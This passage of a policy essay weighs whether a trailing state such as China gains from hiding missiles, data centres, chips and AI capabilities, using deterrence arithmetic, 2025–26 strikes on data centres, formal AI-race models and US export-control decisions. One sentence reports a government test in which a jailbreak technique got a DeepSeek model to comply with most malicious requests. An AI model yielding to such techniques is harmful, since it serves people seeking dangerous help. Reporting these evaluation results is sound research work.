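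Inspectors with access to the training data might find copied answers, but they would struggle to show that a company had collected them deliberately, because so much text on the web now comes from AI models. A log linking the answers to purchased accounts would be much better evidence.

If inspectors found deliberate distillation, the leader would gain no method worth copying, because distillation makes it cheaper to match an existing model but does not by itself produce a better one. American companies would learn which accounts to close, and they would have reason to think that some of the apparent Chinese efficiency came from their own models. The trailing power would have revealed its dependence on the leader, as China might if it declared smuggled chips.

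## Does concealment protect a weaker side's missiles, and would it protect its data centres?

A rival can use a register of sites to learn both how much a state owns and where to strike. The danger is greatest for a state whose force is small enough for one attack to destroy. Survivability is the chance that enough of a force or facility survives an attack to be useful, and for such a state it may depend on hiding part of the force.

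### Why a list costs a small arsenal more

Suppose a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a missile whose location the attacker knows. If the attacker sends two, both fail 4% of the time, so the chance of destroying the missile rises to 96%. The table applies this to a large and a small arsenal.

| Missiles | Hidden | Located | Warheads the attacker needs | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
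| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 992 | 1,984 | 47.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 8.5 |

Hiding eight missiles saves about 7.7 of them in either arsenal, but the small state needs them far more. If five surviving missiles were enough to deter an attack, the large state could publish every location and still have 40 left after a strike. If the small state did the same, it would probably have one or none left, with a 44% chance of none. It would keep at least five only if its rival could not find the hidden eight.

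An equal exchange of lists would not help the small state much either, because its 20 missiles could not destroy 1,000 even if it knew exactly where they were.

The 80% figure is realistic for modern weapons. In a 2017 article in *International Security*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that a large American submarine-launched warhead had about that chance of destroying a hardened missile silo, up from 9% in 1985. But the example assumes that warheads fail independently. In a real attack, a faulty fuse or a mistaken map could make many warheads fail together, and an attacker who worries about that may not trust the average.

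### Can a state still hide its missiles?

Lieber and Press argue that sensors have improved as much as weapons' accuracy. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but the official survey of the air campaign could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Radar satellites and drones have since become much better at finding vehicles. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes how a state that once saw vehicles at a base only occasionally might learn that they tend to arrive every Monday.

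In the example, if sensors found half of the eight hidden missiles, about 4.6 of the small state's 20 would survive. If they found 90%, about 1.6 would. Handing over the list would then reduce the expected number of survivors by less than one, because the attacker already knew most of what was on it. Better sensors make an inventory less revealing, but they leave the weaker state with fewer missiles hidden from an attacker and more reason to guard them.

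Analysts disagree about how far this has gone. In 2020 the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled an American first strike on China and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured. He concluded that China had relied on American doubt about whether such a strike would succeed. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, warned in 2021 that constant surveillance might make mobile missiles vulnerable. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI was unlikely to end nuclear deterrence soon, because an attacker would need to find and destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear forces at once. A defender can also use decoys, jamming and tunnels.

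A state can also hide which sites matter. In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in the deserts of northern China. Suppose 100 of them held missiles. An attacker who knew which ones could aim two warheads at each, 200 in all, and leave four missiles. If the attacker did not know, its best use of 200 warheads would be to aim one at each of 200 silos, and about 47 missiles would survive. It would need 600 warheads to leave only four, so an inventory of the loaded silos would save it 400.

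### China, North Korea and Iran

China openly makes the general argument against disclosure. Its diplomats have told meetings on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that states with such different arsenals cannot be expected to be equally transparent, and that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. Li Bin, a Chinese physicist and arms-control scholar, explained the military reasoning in a 2003 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), writing that vagueness about numbers helped to protect a small force. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. SIPRI estimated that at the start of 2025 China had about 600 warheads and the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile.

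The argument has weakened as the Chinese arsenal has grown. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, but China has not become correspondingly more open. Secrecy also lets China build weapons without having to explain itself. In 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan, a reason that has little to do with survivability.

North Korea's refusal was closer to the example. In 2018, when SIPRI estimated that North Korea had 10 to 20 warheads, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked it to declare its nuclear programme. After his visit that July, the North Korean foreign ministry denounced a "unilateral and gangster-like demand for denuclearization". It objected to declaration and verification, among other things, and complained that the Americans offered nothing comparable in return. In October the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*, citing unnamed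 sources, reported that Kim Jong Un had told Pompeo that submitting a list before the two sides trusted each other would be like handing over a list of targets.

If the report is accurate, a leader with a small arsenal gave the reason we would expect from the arithmetic. No comparable statement by Stalin has surfaced. But Kim may not have meant to give up his weapons, in which case a complete list would also have been dangerous because inspectors could later have used it to catch him keeping some back.

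The United States dropped its demand that North Korea provide a full list before the next summit, held in Hanoi in February 2019, but asked for one there. The summit failed. Trump told reporters that the North Koreans were surprised the Americans knew about some of the sites they raised, so part of the list may have been less secret than Kim thought. North Korea also knew from experience how much a disclosure can reveal. In 2008 it handed over about 18,000 pages of records from its reactor at Yongbyon, and *The Washington Post* reported that American laboratories had found traces of highly enriched uranium on them. At the time, North Korea denied that it was enriching uranium.

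Iran had accepted inspectors but had no bomb when Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, a day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of helping to justify the attack, and some accused inspectors of passing information to Israel. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency until the country had guarantees for the safety of its sites and scientists. Grossi replied that the agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and that its reports did not justify war.

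The attackers did not learn the locations of the main sites from inspectors. An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence agencies were watching the plant under a mountain at Fordow before Iran told the IAEA about it in 2009. The IAEA did regularly report figures for centrifuges and enriched uranium, which would have helped a planner decide which halls mattered, but there is no public evidence that confidential inspection data was used to choose targets.

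Since the strikes, inspection could give an attacker more useful information by revealing whether the bombs worked. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has argued that the agency has no rules for inspecting bombed facilities. The agency also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Unlike an enrichment hall, the uranium could be moved, so an old declaration of its location soon became unreliable.

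Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared the agreement dead in November. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment plants when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In late October the region still had no peace agreement or long-term ceasefire, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

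Some rivals do tell each other where their sensitive sites are. Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations under an agreement not to attack them. The lists cover sites such as reactors and enrichment plants but leave out missile bases, and there are no inspections. Pakistan, the weaker country in conventional forces, gets India's promise not to attack the sites it names. Iran wanted something similar from the IAEA, which cannot stop its members from attacking.

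### How visible is a data centre?

A missile on a lorry can be moved, but a data centre stays in place, draws power continuously and has to get rid of the heat. Its cooling equipment is the main thing that distinguishes it from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this difference becomes less noticeable in smaller data centres. The table measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

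| Size | Power | What shows from above | What a declared address would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A large site that is difficult to conceal | Confirmation of what is inside |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | Confirmation, or the location if the owner had hidden it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Probably the location itself |
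| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since it all fits in a 12-metre container | The location itself |

Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the number of candidate sites also grows quickly as size falls. A 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

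Power records are of limited help in finding a hidden data centre, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a steady load day and night. American officials have identified 137 mining sites in the United States alone. A foreign government would also need to get the records from the utility, and China would not give them to Washington without an agreement. Aircraft can photograph a roof in more detail than satellites can, but a government must either get permission for the flights or risk having the aircraft shot down, as the United States did over the Soviet Union.

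Even at large sites, satellite images show only the building and its cooling, so analysts have to guess at the chips inside. Most of the world's large data centres probably store files and run websites. A declaration would identify the ones that train AI and rank them by size, which would help an attacker in the same way as knowing which Chinese silos hold missiles.

### Data centres under attack in 2026

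In the first days of the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) lists structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires. The guards, fences and cameras at such sites are there to stop intruders. Iran damaged a second Bahrain site in April, and a missile seriously damaged an Amazon centre in Bahrain in late July, according to Herald Business' *Nvidia, Amazon among US tech firms targeted*. By early August the two sides had hit at least five data centres, including one belonging to a bank in Tehran, according to a CNN count relayed in ifeng's *美伊战事新变化* (2026). *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks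 on data centres in the war in Ukraine.

Iran could find these sites without anyone declaring them. Amazon does not normally disclose how many data centres it runs, but the buildings are huge, and Winter-Levy told EnterpriseAM that "they're on Google Maps."

Iran also found a site whose location was not public. In April its armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI complex being built for American companies and their Emirati partner G42. The video included a map with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that two people familiar with the matter later confirmed the location, near an air base that hosts American troops. The United States and China have far stronger intelligence services than Iran, so neither should have much trouble finding a complex of that size.

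Amazon designs its services so that if one data centre fails, others in the same area take over its work. But the sites in a region all lie within 100 kilometres of each other, and Iran damaged several. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers with copies elsewhere kept their data. An AI developer could similarly keep copies of a trained model in several countries or on a few hidden drives, but it could not copy the chips.

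The weaker side in the war lost an AI centre too. In early April an American-Israeli strike hit a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supported Iran's national AI platform, according to Iranian media cited in News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026). Satellite images in Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) show damage to a campus building still visible in June. The university's president said the centre had spent two years training Persian-language models because sanctions kept Iran from getting the technology abroad. He believed the attackers wanted to stop Iran from developing AI.

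That would make the strike an attack on a trailing state's AI programme, but the account of the motive comes from Iran, and a government minister said the war had damaged at least 30 universities. The centre also served hundreds of companies, so it was never a secret, and the strike cannot show whether hiding it would have helped.

The Gulf states responded mostly by planning to disperse their data centres and put some underground. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. It now expects to divide the later phases among several places, Reuters reports, and may put some buildings underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Jamming equipment and nets are fairly cheap defences against drones, while interceptors and underground halls cost much more. Mehr News Agency's *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, an Iranian commentary, notes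 that finished sites cannot be moved and argues that a data centre serving both the economy and military purposes loses its civilian immunity.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Some strategists want data centres to stay vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, whose name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because each could retaliate.

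1. A state that gained sole control of far superior AI could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would therefore try to stop any such project before it succeeded.
3. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, move on to attacks on power and cooling, and finally bomb the data centres.
4. Each state expects this, so none makes an all-out bid.

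Hendrycks and colleagues think this already roughly describes relations between the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that states clarify how a conflict would escalate, build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and be more open about their projects.

The proposal appeals to a trailing power. China could plausibly disrupt an American training run, whereas the Soviet Union could not threaten the American bomb programme in 1946. But China would be vulnerable in the same way, and smaller losses would put it out of the race. If each side destroyed a million of the other's AI chips, China would have about 120,000 left by Epoch AI's count, while American companies would still have many millions.

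Critics doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in 2025 that states could not see each other's progress well enough, had not agreed what would justify an attack, and might not be able to stop a project for long. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that a breakthrough in methods may leave no trace a satellite could detect, and that a false alarm could start a war. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected to the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas this scheme threatens to attack a country for developing a technology. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre on the other's territory would risk nuclear escalation.

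Supporters can answer that a threat does not have to be certain to make a government cautious, and that covert sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war. The 2026 attacks showed that data centres are easy to damage, but they do not settle the matter, because Iran was mainly trying to raise the economic cost of the war and punish companies that served the American military. Iran's threats did not stop the construction of Stargate UAE, whose first 200 megawatts were still due by the end of the year, or cause broad stoppages at more than $100 billion of other Gulf projects. Instead, the threats led owners to consider dispersing their data centres and protecting them with concrete. If the great powers did this, their data centres would become harder to sabotage, and the deterrent would weaken.

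### What would a declared address add?

Declaring the addresses of China's largest data centres would reveal little, since American satellites can probably find them already. The main risk for these sites is that Washington would learn from a declaration which buildings held the most important chips.

Smaller sites would lose more from inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. A site with around 1,000 looks like any other mid-sized building. If China put 50,000 of its estimated 1.12 million chips into 50 such sites, those chips would keep running after an attack on every data centre that satellites could recognise. They would be too few for China to keep up with American developers, but enough to run finished models for its army and essential services.

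They could also train models. If each chip performs 10^15 calculations a second, as the draft treaty estimates, one site with 1,000 H100s would take about four months to perform the roughly 10^25 calculations in the main training run of DeepSeek's V4. In practice, training might take twice as long.

Building a data centre underground would protect it from drones better than it would hide it. The heat still has to come out, and satellites can photograph the digging, as they did at China's silo fields. A small site in an existing mine or bunker, with its cooling mixed in with other buildings' cooling, would be easier to keep secret than a new hall under a mountain.

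Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a threshold of 16 chips, which would put all these smaller sites on the register. A threshold of around 10,000 chips would leave China a hidden reserve that an American strike would probably miss. But China could also use that reserve to break the agreement, because a single site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 calculations in about 12 days.

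## Does secrecy help the trailing side in an AI race?

Hiding chips from an attacker also makes it harder for the leader to know how close its rival is. The leader may rush if it fears a close contest and take its time if it thinks the rival is weak. Several formal models describe how information about a rival affects that choice, and events since January 2025 give some evidence of how the United States chooses.

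### Caution, speed and what each side knows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

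The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give a 33% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public. The risk is higher with public capabilities because any two closely matched teams take risks, however strong they are. When capabilities are secret, only a weak team takes big risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too.

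Lower enmity can make secrecy riskier than openness. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56% under secrecy and 42% under openness.

### A close rival and a distant one

The same formulas show how secrecy affects the trailing team's payoff. When both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity. When each of two teams knows only its own capability, the leader sets its safety level at its own capability divided by one plus the enmity. Safety levels cannot exceed 1. The trailing team never wins, so it gets 1 minus the enmity if the leader's AI works and nothing otherwise. The table assumes a leader with a capability of 1.2 and an enmity of 0.5.

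| Trailing team's capability | Capabilities are | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Trailing team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Secret | 0.8 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | Public | 0.6 | 40% | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | Secret | 0.8 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | Public | 1.0 | 0% | 0.50 |

Secrecy helps the trailing side when it is close behind, because the leader does not know how hard it is being chased. A distant rival does better in the open, where the leader can see that it has time to be careful. At this level of enmity, the dividing line is two-thirds of the leader's capability. China could fall on either side, because it is much further behind in chips than in models.

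If teams could choose what to reveal, those far behind would want to prove it. The leader would then suspect that a silent rival was close, and would cut corners on safety. In the earlier bargaining example, the weak rival hid, so silence was a sign of weakness. How the leader should interpret silence depends on whether the trailing side is more afraid of a bad deal or of a reckless leader.

The calculation assumes that both sides are open, so it does not cover an exchange in which the United States learns a great deal about Chinese chips and China learns little about American ones.

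The model also assumes that the trailing side can tolerate losing to a careful leader. At an enmity of 1, the trailing side's payoff is zero in every row, so it has no reason to reassure the leader. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how a government might come to see losing as intolerable. It might fear that AI would let the United States threaten its survival, and might even start a war to prevent this. Patell and Guest think rivals would find an American promise of restraint harder to believe if they were certain that the United States would gain such power than if they had doubts. So disclosures that proved an overwhelming American lead might let the leader relax but frighten the trailing side.

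### When a lead does not guarantee victory

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the side with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that a side's chance of winning grows with its lead. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of races when decisiveness is 1, and 95% when it is 6.

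In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal and cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, so even states that know they are close stay careful. Openness then helps by stopping weak states from taking risks in a race they cannot win. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing technology with such states, or paying them, to keep them out of the race. A trailing power could therefore gain something by admitting weakness, which the bargaining example did not allow.

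They expect races to become more decisive as research matures and developers learn what extra effort will achieve. If so, disclosure would be safest early, before governments feel much need for it. Daley similarly says of AI agreements that disclosure may reassure or alarm governments, depending on how decisive they think a lead would be.

Their historical examples are more mixed than the model. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret from 1971 and built six bombs without provoking its rivals into a race. But the United States grew suspicious when South Africa refused international inspection of its reactors, and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented an American build-up during the missile gap by sharing its true capabilities.

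Risk also rises when the loser's work can cause a disaster. This seems likely in AI, because trailing developers also build and release powerful models. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely heavily on any one theoretical model, including their own.

### Would a leader wait for a rival it cannot see?

A trailing side may want the leader to slow down while it catches up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when a firm would slow down out of self-interest. In their model, two firms choose their speeds while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Under what they call pacing, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. Pacing is stable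 only if the risk is high enough. At intermediate risk, endless racing is also stable.

The leader gives up its whole lead under pacing, so the follower has a lot to lose if the leader refuses to wait. A small difference in what the leader gains can decide whether it waits. In one numerical example, the leader gains 0.3396 by waiting for a rival that will never slow down and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races.

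Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's newest models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm could use that time to build a lead before its rival responded. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. The firms start level in this version, so the result does not directly apply to what a trailing firm should reveal. But one that kept its models secret for longer would probably give the leader a reason not to wait.

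Faster detection does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two identical firms that can stop permanently, each learning only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is very long, both may keep racing forever. If it is shorter, each is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. When the firms only partly trust each other, a moderate improvement in transparency can therefore eliminate an early halt that a larger improvement would restore.

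Secrecy about safety work can make a leader race harder for a different reason. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an additional motive to finish first, equal to the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the chances it gives each AI of being safe. If the loss is 100, and the leader thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%, finishing first is worth an extra 20. A trailing developer that hides its safety tests gives the leader no reason to revise the 70%.

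Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they think they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid option that could cost them their winnings. They tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and after their opponents had chosen it. This analysis was not planned in advance, and the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only some versions of it. The experiment did not test what happens when players' positions are secret.

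None of these models lets the trailing side choose what to disclose. Emery-Xu and colleagues list that as a question for future work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) comes closer to government policy because its players decide whether to pause or race, but its uncertainty is about whether superintelligence is possible.

### What opacity could buy, and what it could cost

The first argument for secrecy is that Washington cannot easily aim export controls at China's worst shortage if it does not know whether that is memory chips, factory equipment or finished processors. Concealing a bottleneck would also stop American negotiators from simply waiting for it to slow China down. As in the bargaining example, American uncertainty might also win China better terms.

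Secrecy can hurt the trailing side because it leaves the leader to guess. The leader may build faster, as the United States did when it did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, or it may tighten controls. It may refuse to pause because it cannot tell whether its rival has paused. The trailing side may also lose credit for real achievements if outsiders attribute them to smuggling or copying.

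The first months after DeepSeek's breakthrough partly support both answers. DeepSeek published its methods in detail but not the size of its chip stock. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said on television that he understood the company had about 50,000 H100 chips, which it could not discuss because of export controls. He offered no public evidence. Neither DeepSeek's openness about its methods nor Nvidia's denial dispelled the suspicion.

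### How Washington reacted to Chinese results

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department to tighten its export controls. In April the government began requiring export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip.

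American officials had already discussed restricting the H20 under President Biden, before R1 appeared. The government told Nvidia it was concerned that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. DeepSeek's success probably added pressure for the restriction, but the restriction was probably not simply a punishment for showing strength.

In July 2025 the administration reversed course and allowed H20 sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. When Trump agreed in December to license the more powerful H200, Bloomberg reported that officials had been influenced by evidence that Huawei's systems already performed about as well as Nvidia's. If so, China's strength in chips helped loosen the controls, even though its strength in models had led to calls to tighten them.

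In June 2025, during trade talks with the United States, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* that the United States exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its best chip was still a generation behind. He may have been modest, accurate or hoping to avoid more restrictions. Two days later Jeffrey Kessler, who ran American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, an estimate that evidently did not depend on Ren's account.

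In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad public ranking of text models and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). American leaders had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and Axios suggested that this lead might have collapsed. The ranking is limited evidence for that, because it measures which answers users prefer and Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model. DW put the Chinese lag at just a few months and asked whether accusations of intellectual-property theft would cause tensions to boil over.

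Four months later, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. No published evidence shows that Kimi K3 prompted the restriction, though the timing fits. The Megaspeed inquiry predated the model, and lawmakers had wanted such a rule for years.

Tighter controls might not make the race safer even if they slowed China down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market.

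### What American government tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models for the US government. In its first report on DeepSeek in September 2025, it found that the company's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. When testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

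That November Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI rated the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Digital Today reports that the tests covered nine benchmarks in five areas and showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

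DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier in reasoning by three to six months, a smaller gap than CAISI found. A weak state pretending to be further behind would have overstated the gap. Both have an interest in their answers, since DeepSeek wants customers and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, which asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, also aimed to promote American AI abroad. But CAISI credited DeepSeek with efficiency. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

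The eight-month figure compares only publicly released models. It excludes whatever developers in either country keep in their laboratories, where secrecy about capability would matter most.

### China in the argument against slowing down

American officials cited the threat from China to justify developing AI quickly before DeepSeek became famous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios account of private conversations with Biden's senior officials, who weighed every risk from AI against the danger that China might win. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told *The New York Times* that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might be "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

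*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that restraint may be in a country's own interest, because racing raises the risks of AI and makes opponents more likely to race too. The paper is responding to the argument that if each country does better by racing whatever the other does, both will race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

Evidence that China was far behind would weaken Vance's argument only if he was worried about who was ahead. If he doubted that China would keep to a pause, Washington would need proof that Chinese training had stopped, which a low chip count would not provide.

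Some Americans would treat a large lead as a reason for caution. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to race but thought a healthy lead would let it spend time on safety. The leader behaves similarly in Armstrong and colleagues' model. American companies also compete with each other. Fudenberg and Koh recount that when Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of the most advanced models, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the necessary tools. Neither his call nor the letter depended on proof that China was weak.

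Other analysts doubt that China is racing in the sense Americans assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* goes further, arguing that the idea of a race for dominance began as fiction and that the real contest is mostly between companies based in the United States. If they are right, secrecy about its plans does Beijing some harm, because it lets Washington go on assuming the worst. But secrecy might also be useful to a government that wanted to keep the option of racing.

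### Chips, methods and models

Chinese developers have spoken openly about their shortage of chips. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while his company used most of its compute to meet customers' demands. American analysts had probably guessed most of this already.

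Admissions of a chip shortage also helped Americans who wanted to keep the export controls. In January 2025 Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, argued that it was too early to call the controls a failure, because effective ones had begun only in October 2023 and developers were still using chips they had bought earlier. So admitting a shortage can prolong it. Hiding the total supply of chips might still be pointless if outsiders can estimate it, and the suppliers and precise bottlenecks are more valuable secrets. Showing progress in making chips at home, however, may have helped persuade Washington to sell more.

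Training methods are easier to keep secret without alarming anyone. A leader can measure how good a rival's model is without knowing how it was trained, so hiding them need not make the leader overestimate the rival. China's open-weight developers already publish many of their methods, though a limit on training compute could lead to demands that they disclose the rest.

Secrecy about the strongest unreleased models carries the greatest risk of a harmful response from the leader, because a surprise from one of them could convince it that it had lost its advantage. A trailing power that is far behind might benefit from letting others test such a model privately. One that is close might prefer to wait, although by Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning it could then lose the chance of a pause that it wanted. China might therefore reasonably hide its chip suppliers and training recipes while revealing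 something about its best models.

That combination rests on models and on a few American decisions with several possible causes. Ren, Liang and Lin are company executives, and it is unclear whether officials in Beijing approved of their comments or drew the same lessons. A Chinese government assessment of Washington's response to DeepSeek would be better evidence than their remarks, as would American records showing whether CAISI's eight-month estimate changed an export licence decision.
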